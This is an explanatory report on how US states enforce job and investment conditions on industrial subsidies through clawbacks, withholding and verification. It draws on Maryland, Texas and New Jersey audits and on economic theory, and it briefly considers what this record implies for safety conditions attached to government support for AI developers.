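# Are the conditions on public industrial subsidies enforced? The record of clawbacks and performance conditions, and what it implies for safety conditions on AI support

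## What conditions come with industrial subsidies, and how does a clawback work?

An industrial subsidy is money, or something worth money, that a government gives a company to build, hire or invest in a particular place or industry. A US state may help pay for a warehouse, for example. The US federal government has lent to energy companies and helped pay for chip factories, and European governments subsidise firms under European Union rules. The company usually promises something in return, such as employing 500 people by a given date. If the company must fulfil the promise to receive or keep the subsidy, the promise is a performance condition. A clawback is the government's right to recover money it has already paid when the company breaks the condition. US statutes often call this "recapture".

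Whether governments use their right to claw back subsidies is an old question in economic development, and it now applies to AI too. A government could support an AI developer on condition that the developer secure, test or restrict its models. The condition's effectiveness would depend on the government's ability and willingness to act if the developer broke it.

### What governments give and what they ask for

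Forms of support differ in what the government provides and when, and the timing matters if a company later fails to meet its conditions. A grant is cash. A tax credit lowers the company's tax bill, often over several years. A loan must be repaid, usually on easier terms than a bank would offer. With a loan guarantee, the government pays nothing at the start but promises the lender that it will cover the debt if the company cannot. Governments also give land or build the roads and sewer lines a site needs. The Maryland Department of Commerce's *Maryland Jobs Development Act Consolidated Incentives Performance Report* (2026) explains that companies generally receive grants and loans up front, while many tax credits arrive a year at a time.

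One deal often combines several forms of subsidy. In 2016 the sportswear company Under Armour agreed to open a large distribution centre at Sparrows Point, near Baltimore. The Maryland Department of Commerce's *Under Armour Announces Plan to Open E-Commerce Distribution House in Maryland* (2016) describes a package built around a $2 million conditional loan from the state. The state also put $2 million into property and infrastructure, and a new law exempted construction materials at the site from sales tax. The company could apply for tax credits as well, and Baltimore County proposed a further $200,000 conditional loan for equipment. Everyone involved cited a figure of about 1,000 jobs.

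A conditional loan is in effect a grant with the clawback written in from the start. The state pays out the money, forgives the debt if the company meets its targets, and asks for repayment if not. The *Maryland Economic Development Assistance Authority and Fund (MEDAAF) Annual Financial Status Report* (2014), by the Maryland Department of Business and Economic Development, which then ran the scheme, gives totals for 77 conditional loans and grants worth $34.9 million. The state had forgiven $17.6 million since 2000, and companies had repaid $11.2 million because they missed their targets. The rest was still running. Repayment was ordinary enough that the department named recoveries among the things keeping the fund solvent.

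Job requirements are the most common condition, and they can cover hours, wages and duration as well as headcount. Maryland's Job Creation Tax Credit is worth $3,000 or $5,000 for each full-time position. The position must pay at least 150 percent of the state minimum wage and stay filled for three years after the company receives the credit. Other programmes require companies to invest a certain amount or stay where they are. For example, Maryland can recover a biotechnology tax credit from an investor if the company that received the investment stops operating from a Maryland headquarters within two years.

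Some retention promises last much longer. *Economic Developers Working “Smarter” With Incentives* (2013), an article in the trade magazine Area Development, describes a clothing maker in Newark, New Jersey, that promised to keep 120 employees in the city for at least 15 years in return for cheap finance. Its president said that if the company broke this promise, it would end up with worse terms than it could have had on the open market.

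Conditions on conduct are a looser group, covering what the company may spend the money on, how it trains its staff and how it runs the site. A safety condition on an AI developer would belong in this group.

### Remedies before and after payment

When a company misses a condition, what the government can do depends mostly on how much it has already paid.

Under a payment-on-performance design, the government pays nothing until someone has verified that the company met the condition, so it can refuse to pay if the company falls short. Kentucky used this design when Ford retooled its Louisville plants. Ford could reclaim up to $240 million out of tax revenue over ten years, but only after it had invested and begun to hire. Many of Maryland's tax credits work similarly, since a company that doesn't meet the statutory requirements never receives its certificate.

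If a subsidy is paid in instalments, the government can withhold one. A company with Maryland's One Maryland credit, which is for investment in poorer counties, may not use the credit in a year when its jobs fall below a threshold, though it can resume once employment recovers. A government can also reduce the payments, or end the contract and all future payments. Florida's tax refund programme for selected industries, as Area Development described it in 2013, used both remedies. A company might have an award of $2 million, payable at $200,000 a year for ten years, and each year it had to prove its jobs and wages before it was paid. If it reached at least 80 percent of its goal, it typically received a proportionate share less a penalty. Below 80 percent, it left the programme and lost all remaining payments.

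All of these remedies deal with money the government still holds, whereas a clawback recovers subsidies it has already given. *Key Reforms*, a guide from Good Jobs First, a US group that campaigns for stricter subsidy rules, describes the usual scale of repayment. A company that falls 10 percent short of its target pays back 10 percent of the subsidy. A large shortfall may bring a steeper penalty, and a company that shuts down or leaves the state may owe the full amount with interest.

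If the company cannot or will not pay, the government's last resort is any security it took at the outset. This may be collateral, which is property the company pledged and the government can seize and sell, or a guarantee, which is someone else's promise to pay. A guarantee's value depends on who gives it. Under the Maryland fund's rules in 2014, the county or city where a project was located had to share in most direct awards to companies, and could do so by guaranteeing part of the state's money. When the state calls on such a guarantee, the guaranteed part of the loss moves from the state's budget to the local government's.

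Only clawback and the use of security require the government to recover money. With the other remedies, the government still holds the money and the company has to argue for it. John Lenio, an incentives adviser at the property firm CBRE, told Area Development that some companies prefer payment after performance because they then run less risk of having to repay. But a company that needs cash to build a factory gets little help from a payment that arrives after the factory opens.

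### From a missed target to a repayment

Suppose a company takes a conditional loan from Maryland and promises 500 jobs by a certain date. Five things have to happen before the state recovers any of the money.

The company has to report its headcount. In Maryland, staff send reminders before the report is due. If it is more than 60 days late, a finance specialist takes over and can pursue the report or waive it in writing.

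The next step is verification, which means checking the company's report against evidence the company does not control. Good Jobs First recommends using unemployment insurance records, which employers already have to file for another purpose. Its 2012 survey of state programmes found that many agencies made no independent check. For its Job Creation Tax Credit, Maryland relies on an independent accountant, who certifies after three years whether the company owes anything.

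Next, someone has to find that the company is in breach. This takes a legal judgment as well as a count of employees. The contract may be vague about whether part-time staff qualify, or about which day's payroll matters, and the company will have its own reading. Maryland's agreements let the state declare a default if the recipient breaks any provision.

The fourth step is the decision to act, and the rules for it can differ sharply even within one agency. Maryland officials cannot waive the statutory requirements of a tax credit, but they have considerable discretion over loans and grants. When a company misses its employment goals, the Maryland Department of Commerce lets its managers either proceed with a clawback or, "depending on company and economic conditions", modify the goals. The department describes coaching businesses and adjusting their requirements as common practice, and it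 wants to keep "strong working relationships" with them. Once officials have lowered a target to what the company achieved, the company is in compliance and the record shows no breach to enforce.

The last step is collection. The state sends a bill, and may agree to a payment plan, add late fees or ask the attorney general to pursue the debt. Once a payment is more than 180 days late, managers must either charge off the account, which means booking it as a loss, or explain in writing why they have not. The state may still recover the money after a charge-off. Maryland charged off a $6 million loan in 2003 and had recovered all of it, with interest, by 2006.

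If officials stop at any of the five steps, the company keeps the money.

### Under Armour's repayment

Under Armour's loan went through all five. The company appears in the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Clawbacks* (2026), a published list of recoveries, with an award of $2 million dated to fiscal year 2019. This is almost certainly the conditional loan announced in 2016, since the amount and the fund are the same. Officials found the company 344 jobs short and charged $4,000 for each missing job:

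344 × $4,000 = $1,376,000

Under Armour had already repaid $1,264,000 in a clawback in 2022, so the balance was

$1,376,000 − $1,264,000 = $112,000

The state recorded that sum as collected in fiscal year 2025, some eight years after the announcement.

At $4,000 a job, a $2 million loan corresponds to 500 jobs, which suggests that the contract required about half the 1,000 jobs in the press release. If so, Under Armour delivered 156 of the 500 and kept $624,000. The 2022 payment corresponds to 316 missing jobs, so the shortfall seems to have grown by 28 between the two calculations. These are inferences from the rate, and the contract may have been more complicated.

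Maryland recovered almost 69 percent of the $2 million award, but the entry's amount column shows only $112,000, which is under 6 percent. The larger payment appears only in the comment beside the smaller one. Both percentages leave out the $2 million of property and infrastructure, because the clawback applied only to the loan and the value of the property and infrastructure was in the site, not in a debt that the state could call in.

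### Why some states have to attach conditions

Many American governments have a constitutional duty to ask for something in return for a subsidy. In the nineteenth century, states and cities borrowed heavily to back railways and other private ventures. Many failed and left taxpayers with the debts, so states amended their constitutions. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, sorts the amendments by what they forbid. Credit clauses stop a government from lending its credit to private parties, stock clauses stop it from owning shares, and gift clauses stop it from making donations. *Outlawing Favoritism* (Mitchell, Riches and colleagues, 2020) points out that nearly every state constitution contains provisions that, on a plain reading, make targeted business subsidies illegal.

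States still pay such subsidies because courts have allowed spending on private companies when it serves a public purpose. The rule lets a private party benefit as long as the public benefits enough (Libgober, 2025). It binds states and their local governments but has no federal equivalent, so conditions on federal money have to come from statutes and contracts. Many states word the rule almost identically (New Mexico Legislative Council Service, 2024), but courts differ widely in how strictly they apply it.

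The most recent major ruling comes from Texas. In 2004 the City of Corsicana and Navarro County pledged a share of future sales tax to help build a store for Gander Mountain, an outdoor retailer that was to anchor a new shopping centre. A local non-profit borrowed $10 million for construction and used the tax money, about $150,000 a quarter, to make the loan payments. After the store closed in 2015, the city and county stopped paying and asked the courts to declare the agreements unconstitutional, arguing that the public purpose had ended when the store closed. Two lower courts agreed.

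On 8 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Texas reversed the lower courts in *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A. v. City of Corsicana and Navarro County*. It rejected the argument by JPMorgan Chase, the lender, that a 1987 amendment authorising economic development grants exempted them entirely from the gift clauses. The court held that a development grant must still bring the public a benefit in return, its main aim must be a public purpose, and the government must keep enough control over the money to ensure that purpose is achieved. But the relevant purpose was economic development in general. The shopping centre had kept trading and producing tax revenue, and a seller of recreational vehicles had moved into the empty store.

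The judges also thought the deal probably had enough controls. Payments began only once the store had opened, the money could go only towards the construction debt, and the amounts rose and fell with sales in the shopping centre. The judges singled out the first control, payment on performance, as a guard against advancing public money for speculative projects, one of the abuses that had led to the gift clauses. The record was thin, so the judges sent the case back to the trial court without finally settling the dispute.

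The most useful part of the opinion for anyone drafting a subsidy is the court's observation that the city and county could have made their payments depend on Gander Mountain staying open, but had not. They could not rely on the constitution to add that condition afterwards. The court did not have to consider whether a government with a clawback clause must use it, because nobody in Corsicana was trying to recover money already paid.

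## Why might a government not enforce its own conditions?

Corsicana and Navarro County could easily have enforced a condition that Gander Mountain stay open, since they would only have had to stop paying. The decision to enforce is harder when a company has already received the money, has missed its target and still employs several hundred people. Even competent and honest officials may then have reasons not to enforce the condition.

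### Threats that lose their purpose

A government threatens to claw back a subsidy so that the company will try harder to keep its promise. Once the company has missed the target, carrying out the threat cannot change how hard it tried, but could still lead it to lay off more people or go to court. A threat can therefore be worth making before an investment but not worth carrying out afterwards, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

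*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) sets out the problem in general form, with a flood plain as one example. Society would be better off with no houses there, but if people do build them, the government will want to protect the houses with dams and levees. Even if it announces that it will build no defences, people can work out that it will change its mind once the houses are standing. They therefore build, and the army's engineers then construct the levees.

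The proof needs only two periods. Applied to a subsidy, let x₁ be the company's early decision about how hard to try, x₂ its later decisions, π₂ the government's later decision about how strictly to claw back, and S the benefit to society. X₁ and X₂ describe how the company's decisions respond to policy. The best policy, planned in advance, satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

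The first two terms are the effects of a stricter clawback when the government carries it out. The rest of the expression is the deterrent effect, which is the change in the company's early effort multiplied by the value of that effort. An official who decides in the second period can no longer change that early effort, so they ignore the deterrent effect. If deterrence was the main reason for the clawback, the official will choose a weaker one than the government planned.

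Such an official does what is best from the time of the decision onward, but has no reason to consider how companies' expectations of that decision affected what they had already done. Kydland and Prescott did not think these officials were "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted.

Discretion can also appear to work at first. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that kept adjusting an investment tax credit to suit the current state of the economy, while firms learned to anticipate the adjustments. In one run, the economy did better for two rounds, deteriorated after the third, and ended up decidedly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. The simulation was about smoothing the business cycle, so it gives no estimate for clawbacks, but something similar could happen to an agency that excuses one company after another. Each decision would save jobs, but the harm would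 come later, once new applicants had learned to expect the same leniency.

They proposed a simple rule that makes any deviation obvious, with procedures that make the rule slow to change except in an emergency. Maryland's tax credits, whose statutory requirements cannot be waived, come closer to this than its loans and grants.

### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem in socialist economies around 1980. State enterprises knew the government would cover their losses, so they paid little attention to profit. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, which an organisation has when it expects someone to rescue or excuse it if it fails. Economists later applied the idea to market economies too (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, 2003).

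Many explanations of the problem were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that financial self-interest is enough to cause it. In their model, a bank lends one unit of capital to an entrepreneur whose project may be good or poor. A good project finishes in one period and makes a profit. A poor one needs a second unit and a second period, and the bank cannot tell which kind it has financed until the first unit has been spent.

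Suppose a completed poor project returns 1.4 units to the bank (the figure is invented). The bank will have lent 2 units and lost 0.6, so it would rather never have funded the project. But if it stops after the first period, it loses the full unit it has already lent, so it lends again. An entrepreneur with a poor project can foresee this and will apply for the loan. The threat of being cut off would have deterred the entrepreneur if the bank could have made it credible.

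A public funder is likely to be even more lenient. Dewatripont and Maskin considered a lender that counts the entrepreneur's benefit from finishing a project as well as its own return. Such a lender might refinance a project that returned only 0.8 units on the second loan, if finishing it were worth another 0.3 to the entrepreneur. A state that counts local wages as a benefit is in a similar position. It can also be lenient without sending more money, since letting a company keep a subsidy it owes back has a similar effect.

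Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the money between lenders could harden the budget constraint. If the first bank has no money left to lend, it must persuade a second bank to finance the rest. The second bank cannot see how well the first has monitored the project and will want a share of the return. The first bank then has less reason to monitor, so the project is worth less and refinancing it may no longer be profitable. They also noted a simpler idea from other research, that a new deal is harder to make when more parties have to agree to it. For subsidies, this suggests that an amendment needing the consent of a legislature or an independent board would be harder to get than one an agency can sign alone.

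It is uncertain how far the theory applies to American states. Maskin (1996) observed that the decentralised economies of the West seemed much less prone to soft budget constraints than those of Eastern Europe, though not immune. But a state agency may be the only funder that matters in a single subsidy deal, in which case the single-lender model fits better.

### Credit for the announcement

Both theories would apply to a government that cared only about the public good. Politicians also want to be re-elected, and Jensen and Malesky, in *Incentives to Pander*, argue that subsidies are unusually useful for this. A governor cannot move a state closer to its markets or quickly produce better-educated workers, but can hand over a cheque at a ribbon-cutting and take credit for a factory that might have come anyway. If the company goes elsewhere, a generous offer shows that the governor tried.

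*Pass the Bucks*, by Jensen, Malesky and colleagues, used a 2009 survey experiment with 1,974 Americans to test whether offering tax incentives wins governors votes. Respondents imagined that their state had competed for a factory with 1,000 jobs. The experiment randomly varied whether the state won the factory and whether it had offered a larger tax incentive than its rivals. When the state lost, the larger offer still gained the governor about 5 percent of the vote, and about 11 percent among independents. When the state won, the larger offer made almost no difference in a simple comparison of the groups. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that incentives help governors avoid blame than that they help them claim credit, though the responses were about a hypothetical factory.

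Politicians may gain more from announcing a subsidy than from checking its results. Jensen, Malesky and Walsh (2015), in *Competing for global capital or local voters?*, compared US cities run by elected mayors with cities where an elected council hires a professional manager. After adjusting for differences such as population, they found that the mayors' cities gave about 30 percent more money per project and were 9 percent less likely to require a later evaluation against performance criteria. This pattern is consistent with that explanation, but the cities may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

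None of this work measures clawbacks directly, but it plausibly extends to them, because a governor who has celebrated 1,000 jobs can enforce the condition only by admitting that many of them never came. That admission is easier once everyone can see the failure. When Dell closed a heavily subsidised assembly plant in North Carolina, the governor, a strong supporter of incentives, demanded all the money back. State and local officials recovered $28 million, Good Jobs First reported, although Dell disputed whether it owed up to $6 million in tax credits. Enforcement also put no jobs at the plant at risk, because it had already closed.

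Voters' attitudes may depend on what politicians tell them. In an interview with the Mercatus Center, Jensen and Malesky said that the political benefit of incentives disappeared when people saw the cost as higher taxes or less money for schools. A governor who presented a clawback as money for schools might therefore gain politically, but Jensen and Malesky did not test that.

### When does breaking a condition pay?

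A company can anticipate all this when it decides whether to comply. Leaving aside its reputation and its future dealings with the government, it does better to comply if the cost of complying is below its expected loss from a breach:

L = p(a·W + b·r·P)

Here p is the chance that the government detects the breach. W is the money the government has not yet paid, and a is the chance that it then withholds that money. P is the money it has already paid, b is the chance that it demands repayment, and r is the share it manages to collect.

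Take a subsidy of $100 million and a condition that costs the company $20 million to meet. Suppose that p = 0.8, a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and r = 0.4. All these values are invented. If the government pays everything up front, W is zero and

L = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $100 million = $16 million

Breaking the condition saves the company $20 million and costs it $16 million on average, so breach pays. If the government pays only on performance, P is zero and

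L = 0.8 × 0.9 × $100 million = $72 million

Complying now leaves the company much better off, although only the timing of payment differs between the two cases. Once the government detects a breach, the company can expect to lose 90 percent of the money still unpaid, but only 20 percent (0.5 × 0.4) of the money it has already received.

If the subsidy is paid up front, better monitoring alone would not help much. Even if the government detected every breach, L would rise only to $20 million, exactly the cost of complying. Withholding a small part of the subsidy would be more effective. With these values, each unpaid dollar deters as much as $4.50 already paid, and the government could make compliance worthwhile by withholding just over $7 million of the $100 million.

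Withholding payment works only while the government still has money left to pay. W is the amount unpaid when the company decides whether to comply, so it shrinks with each instalment. If payments end in the eighth year, a ten-year condition may be well protected in the third year but barely protected in the ninth. This matters especially for conditions that require conduct to continue indefinitely, as some safety conditions on AI developers would.

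Payment on performance also has a commitment problem, because the company must build first and trust the government to pay later. Kydland and Prescott made a similar point about oil companies, which may not invest in new supplies if they expect the government to tax away the profits once the wells exist. A company that doubts that the government will pay may ask for a larger award or insist on being paid up front.

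### What enforcement costs the government

The company has to guess a and b, but the government at least partly chooses them. When a company that has already been paid misses its target, officials can expect to recover r·P by enforcing the condition, and they also gain from a reputation for firmness. But they have to weigh these benefits against the cost of litigation, the risk of causing further job losses or pushing the company into insolvency, and the embarrassment of admitting that the project failed.

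In the example, the government could expect to collect $40 million of its $100 million. Suppose officials estimate that enforcement would cost $30 million in further job losses and possible insolvency, $5 million in litigation and $10 million in political damage. That totals $45 million, so they will enforce only if they think a reputation for firmness is worth more than $5 million. These numbers are also invented, and officials rarely calculate this precisely. But most of the costs arrive within months and fall on the people making the decision, while the reputation helps later governments dealing with other companies.

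If officials give reputation no weight, they will excuse the breach. Once companies expect that, b and the expected loss on money already paid both fall towards zero, so the clawback clause in the contract no longer affects anyone's behaviour.

Insolvency also makes clawbacks least reliable when the government most needs them. A company that missed its target because sales collapsed may have no cash to repay the subsidy. Demanding the full amount could bankrupt it, leaving the state as one creditor among many and the remaining workers without jobs.

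Officials who enforce conditions sometimes benefit quickly. The Texas Enterprise Fund, a large state fund for attracting employers, depends on money from the legislature. A critical audit in 2014 made leniency risky for the people running the fund. The governor's office then stepped up its monitoring, and the state cancelled contracts with 16 companies in two years. NBC DFW's *Texas Sharpens Its Claws on Clawbacks* linked the fund's survival to its credibility.

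### The case for rewriting a deal

Leniency is sometimes the right decision rather than a failure of commitment. Subsidy contracts often last ten years or more, and nobody can list in advance every recession, war or change in technology that might make a target impossible. Suppose a company has built its factory and hired 600 of the promised 1,000 people when demand collapses across its industry. It expects to hire the rest two years late. If the government claws back the subsidy now, the state could lose the 600 existing jobs as well as the other 400. If the government extends the deadline, the company survives and the public may still get most of what it paid for.

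Officials in Texas used this argument when they were criticised for amending contracts. In the Texas Tribune (2014), a spokeswoman for Governor Rick Perry said the fund's goal was long-term job creation, and that letting companies restructure their contracts after an unexpected obstacle served that goal. Kutak Rock, a law firm, makes a related complaint on behalf of business, using two cases to argue that it is unfair to make a company return its entire award when it performed for most of a long agreement and stopped near the end.

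Rigid enforcement could also deter companies with ambitious projects. Dewatripont and Maskin extended their model to include a slow project that is very profitable if financed to completion. Lenders who always refuse a second loan cut off good slow projects as well as bad ones. Capable entrepreneurs then choose quicker, less valuable projects, and everyone can end up worse off than with softer lenders. By the same reasoning, a state that never relaxes its conditions may attract companies that make modest, safe promises and lose those attempting something difficult.

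A contract can scale repayment to the shortfall, which deals with most of Kutak Rock's complaint. It can also provide for some shocks in advance, for example by extending the deadline if employment in the whole industry falls by a tenth. Kydland and Prescott's argument allows for this, since a rule can depend on events that everyone can observe. But no list of events will be complete, and a government that refused every unforeseen request would sometimes destroy value for both sides. The strongest case for renegotiation therefore still holds, but it justifies changing a contract only when circumstances have changed, not excusing every company that falls short.

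The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, but the terms of the amendment help. Suppose the company in the example was to receive $100 million for its 1,000 jobs, or $100,000 a job. If the state lowers the target to 600 jobs and the subsidy to $60 million, it still pays $100,000 a job. If it lowers the target but not the subsidy, it pays about $167,000 a job, in effect giving the company an extra $40 million. A delay with no cut in the subsidy is harder to judge, because the state may eventually get every job it paid for.

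When a company asks for relief well before its deadline and can point to a shock outside its control, officials can check its explanation while they can still refuse. After the deadline, they are deciding whether to record a breach at all. An early request doesn't prove good faith, though, because a company may know years ahead that it will miss the deadline.

It also matters whether the government publishes the change and the reasons for it. *Who's Afraid of Sunlight?* (Jensen and Thrall, 2019) studied public records requests for Texas Enterprise Fund files and found that companies were more likely to challenge a request if they had renegotiated their job targets downwards. Companies that had already faced a formal clawback were less likely to object. Jensen and Thrall guessed in ProMarket (2021) that these companies had less left to hide, because their names were already in a public database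 of failed commitments. Companies may also have had other reasons for secrecy, such as commercial information in their applications.

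## Do agencies check what subsidised companies report?

The worked example in the last section assumed that the government detects four in five breaches. How close a real agency comes to that rate depends on how it checks the reports companies send. If it accepts a total signed by an executive without checking it, it will find only the breaches that companies admit.

### The 2012 survey of state programmes

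*Money Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012) is a survey of these checks by Good Jobs First. It is old and comes from an advocacy group, but it covers 238 major programmes across all 50 states and the District of Columbia, with a combined cost of more than $11 billion a year. The researchers read each programme's statute and regulations, asked the agency to confirm their reading, and scored the programme from 0 to 100. Reporting, verification, types of penalty, strictness of penalties and disclosure of enforcement counted for up to 20 points each.

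Companies had to report their results in 215 of the 238 programmes, but in 67 of those no agency verified the reports independently. The other 23 programmes did not require reports, so 90 of the 238, or 38 percent, had no independent check.

Penalties were more common. The rules of 178 programmes included one, and another 41 paid only on performance. But 84 of the 178 either let officials decide whether to apply the penalty or allowed exceptions, for example when a company had made a "good faith effort". Only 14 programmes published the names of companies they had penalised and the amounts.

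Mattera and colleagues originally wanted to measure how willing agencies were to impose penalties, but many agencies had no data or would not share it. Some officials also seemed to exaggerate their strictness, while others seemed to play it down to avoid alarming businesses. The researchers instead scored whether an agency posted enforcement data online, reasoning that agencies that take enforcement seriously publish it. The scores therefore describe rules and publicity better than they describe what officials did.

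The survey gave the Texas Enterprise Fund 85 out of 100 for enforcement. Programmes received either 20 points or none for verification, so those without it could score at most 80. The survey must therefore have credited the fund with checking its companies' reports, but two years later state auditors found that about half the checks they tested were inadequate.

*Financial Exposure* (Tarczynska, Wen and Furtado 2022), a later Good Jobs First study, found that 154 of 250 state programmes (62 percent) named the companies they subsidised, up from 55 percent in 2014. Only 37 programmes showed both the jobs promised and the jobs created, and only 16 fully disclosed their clawbacks and other enforcement. Disclosure varied even within states. North Carolina described its grants in detail but published no recipient data on its sales tax exemptions for data centres.

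Nevada improved most, rising from second-last place to first after a 2015 law required the state to publish what individual companies received. The law followed a public outcry over a package worth more than $1 billion for the carmaker Tesla. But Tarczynska and colleagues could not check whether the published figures were accurate, so their study cannot show whether agencies verify more than they did in 2012.

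States have also passed laws requiring regular reviews of major tax incentives. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Better Incentive Information* (2016) counted 17 states, plus the District of Columbia, that had adopted or strengthened such requirements since the start of 2012. These reviews assess whether a programme works, not whether a particular company kept its promise, but they can still help with compliance because some of the laws require agencies to share data.

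### How an agency can check a headcount

An agency with access to unemployment insurance records can check them for each employee a company claims. Maryland used a simpler method, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts, giving companies' job figures to University of Baltimore researchers, who compared the totals with state employment records. When auditors examined Wisconsin's development agency in 2015, it was still letting companies report their own job and wage figures. The same agency would later have to check Foxconn's headcount.

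Privacy rules can stop agencies from using tax records to check what companies report. Oklahoma's Quality Jobs Program dealt with this by having each company sign an agreement with three state agencies when it joined. The agreement set out how officials could share the company's tax data and what penalties they faced for mishandling it.

Officials can also visit the site and compare the company's report with its payroll. This takes more staff time, but a visit can reveal that a job is part-time or in another town. Maryland uses an accountant's certificate for its Job Creation Tax Credit, but the value of such a certificate depends on what the accountant had to examine.

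### What auditors found in Texas

The critical audit that made leniency risky for the Texas Enterprise Fund was largely about verification. The Texas State Auditor's Office's *An Audit Report on the Texas Enterprise Fund* (2014) covered the fund's first ten years, when the governor's office awarded about $506 million to 115 projects. The auditors selected one annual compliance report from each of 88 projects. The governor's office had checked 81 of these reports, but 40 of the checks were inadequate because the office had not required detailed information about the jobs. Some companies had sent only a summary. Companies reported creating 48,317 jobs by the end of 2012, but the auditors concluded that nobody could determine the true number.

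State employment records did not solve the problem, because the workforce agency supplied one total per company for the whole of Texas, while a contract might cover a single site. Of the 115 projects, 71 involved companies with several Texas locations. On one worksheet, staff noted that the comparison "cannot be used for verification purposes for this project". When the comparison could not be used, staff did no further checks.

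The auditors then visited six companies and went through their records. The aircraft manufacturer Triumph Aerostructures had counted about 450 jobs that did not qualify:

- 174 contractors
- 144 jobs that had not been filled for 12 consecutive months
- 110 jobs that were not full-time
- 8 jobs in Everett, Washington
- 14 jobs with other problems

Triumph had paid a penalty for missing its target, but the auditors estimated that these errors had made the penalty about $993,000 too low. The governor's office had not asked Triumph for detailed job data. It had reviewed detailed lists from the bank Comerica and from Samsung's chip factory in Austin, and the auditors found both companies' figures accurate. Results from six companies chosen by the auditors don't establish an error rate for the whole fund, but they do suggest that a list of individual jobs is much more useful than a total.

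In reply, the governor's office agreed that it could improve some of its administration, but said that many of the key problems dated from the fund's early years and that the programme had to stay flexible to compete with other states. The office was partly right about the timing, since it had no policy on monitoring compliance before 2008, but Triumph's faulty report was for 2012.

### What auditors found in New Jersey

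In *New Jersey Economic Development Authority* (2019), the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller audited the agency that runs the state's tax incentives, which had approved nearly $11 billion in credits. The auditors sampled 48 projects, of which 37 had to create or keep jobs. They compared companies' lists of employees with state labour records, person by person. In 24 of the 37 projects, they could not substantiate a total of 2,993 jobs.

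| Problem | Jobs |
|---|---|
| The company's report was missing or did not name employees | 1,362 |
| The employee was not in state labour records | 726 |
| The company claimed the same employee under two programmes | 644 |
| The employee did not have wages in all four quarters | 261 |

The largest group among these nearly 3,000 jobs consists of jobs the auditors could not test, and the 644 employees claimed twice may all have been real, so the total is not a count of invented jobs. The comptroller, Philip Degnan, told legislators, "We are not alleging that the job was not, in fact, created," according to *Senate, Assembly Dig Into Audit Faulting NJ Incentive Programs*, an article from the state business association NJBIA. The auditors put the resulting excess awards at about $3.9 million, which is small compared with the $812 million approved for the sampled projects.

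The lack of checks had nevertheless hidden some breaches. Two companies in a job-retention programme had employed fewer people than required for part of the five years after their awards. The authority had never compared their reports with the labour records, so it did not know about the breaches and had not tried to recover any money.

The authority agreed with many of the recommendations but disputed some findings. It said 88 percent of the doubtful jobs came from older programmes, and that the sample did not represent all its awards, which the auditors accepted. It also argued that labour records could not settle every case, because the incentive programmes had their own definitions of employment, and that it had no legal power to demand Social Security numbers. Without a unique identifier, matching employees to labour records can fail when someone uses a nickname or changes surname.

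The authority had hired an accounting firm in 2017, on a three-year contract worth $500,000, to examine companies' certificates. In the six reports it completed, the firm found no significant problems. But it used only the limited procedures it had agreed with the authority, and these did not include a full comparison with labour records.

By 2025 the authority had fixed some of these problems. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Follow-Up Report* (2025) reviewed 11 open recommendations and examined awards to 223 projects, worth $1.1 billion, that the authority had certified in 2022 and 2023. The authority had carried out four of the recommendations in full, five in part and one not at all. The comptroller could not test the last because the programmes had closed to new applicants. The authority had also recovered, or deducted from awards, $3.4 million that it had granted improperly.

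The follow-up also revisited 12 projects in the state's main jobs programme, Grow New Jersey. The first audit had questioned 90 employees who were missing from labour records and 263 who might not have worked full-time. The authority either substantiated the jobs each company needed or found that the company had since left the programme. This supports Degnan's caution about the original total, though the authority used some discretion because so many years had passed.

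Outside checks remained weak. The accounting firm was still reviewing only Grow New Jersey, using the same procedures. The authority had cited a second external auditor as part of its response, but by June 2024 that auditor had not audited any of the five programmes.

The authority had begun testing each year whether projects in two programmes still brought the state enough economic benefit to justify their credits. In eight instances, involving two projects, its calculation showed too little benefit for the full award, but the authority did not notice until the comptroller's staff pointed this out. It then corrected a data-entry error and added jobs and costs it had left out, and both projects passed.

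### Deciding which jobs count

Even with complete payroll data, an agency may be unable to tell whether a company kept its promise if the contract does not define the jobs it requires. The Texas State Auditor's Office found that 107 of 110 contracts requiring full-time jobs did not define "full-time", so an official could not tell whether someone working 30 hours a week counted. In Virginia, more than a dozen agencies used different definitions of a job until a working group agreed on a common one.

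A company can also reach its target with jobs that already existed elsewhere. Illinois awarded one of its largest tax credits for jobs at particular sites, but had no data on whether recipients were cutting jobs elsewhere in the state. After the Chicago Tribune investigated, the governor announced in November 2015 that the credit would depend on a company's total employment in Illinois.

Even a statewide count can mislead if a company buys another employer, because its headcount rises without any hiring. In Texas, the hospital group Scott & White wrongly reported 96 jobs as new after a merger. It also included an estimated 554 jobs outside the county named in its contract. It had exceeded its target without these jobs, but the errors still mattered because surplus jobs could allow a company to end its obligations early.

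The date of the count matters too. The authority said New Jersey's rules allowed an employee hired on the last day of a month to count for that month. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller reported that one company hired six people in the last two weeks of its reporting period, presumably to reach its target. Triumph's contract in Texas avoided this by requiring each job to be filled for 12 consecutive months, but that rule works only if the agency can see when people joined and left.

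Using a single year's figures can also distort estimates of what a project is worth. New Jersey's annual test applied the current year's jobs and pay to the whole life of a project. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller tried this on a hypothetical company whose headcount varied between 190 and 240 over eight years while its average salary rose from $100,000 to about $191,000. The estimated benefit was $31.5 million using the final year's figures, compared with $24.8 million using eight-year averages. The final headcount was below average, so the overestimate came from applying the latest salaries to earlier years.

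Conditions that do not involve a simple headcount can be even harder to verify. Texas awarded $50 million to the Texas A&M University System and a biotechnology company, Lexicon Genetics, for a genomics institute. The 2005 contract let the university count "indirect" jobs elsewhere in the biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries. Nine years later, the governor's office had still not worked out how to verify them. A safety condition on an AI developer could also be hard to verify, since no routine filing like a wage report would show whether the company had secured or tested its models properly. The contract would have to specify what evidence the developer must produce and who could inspect it.

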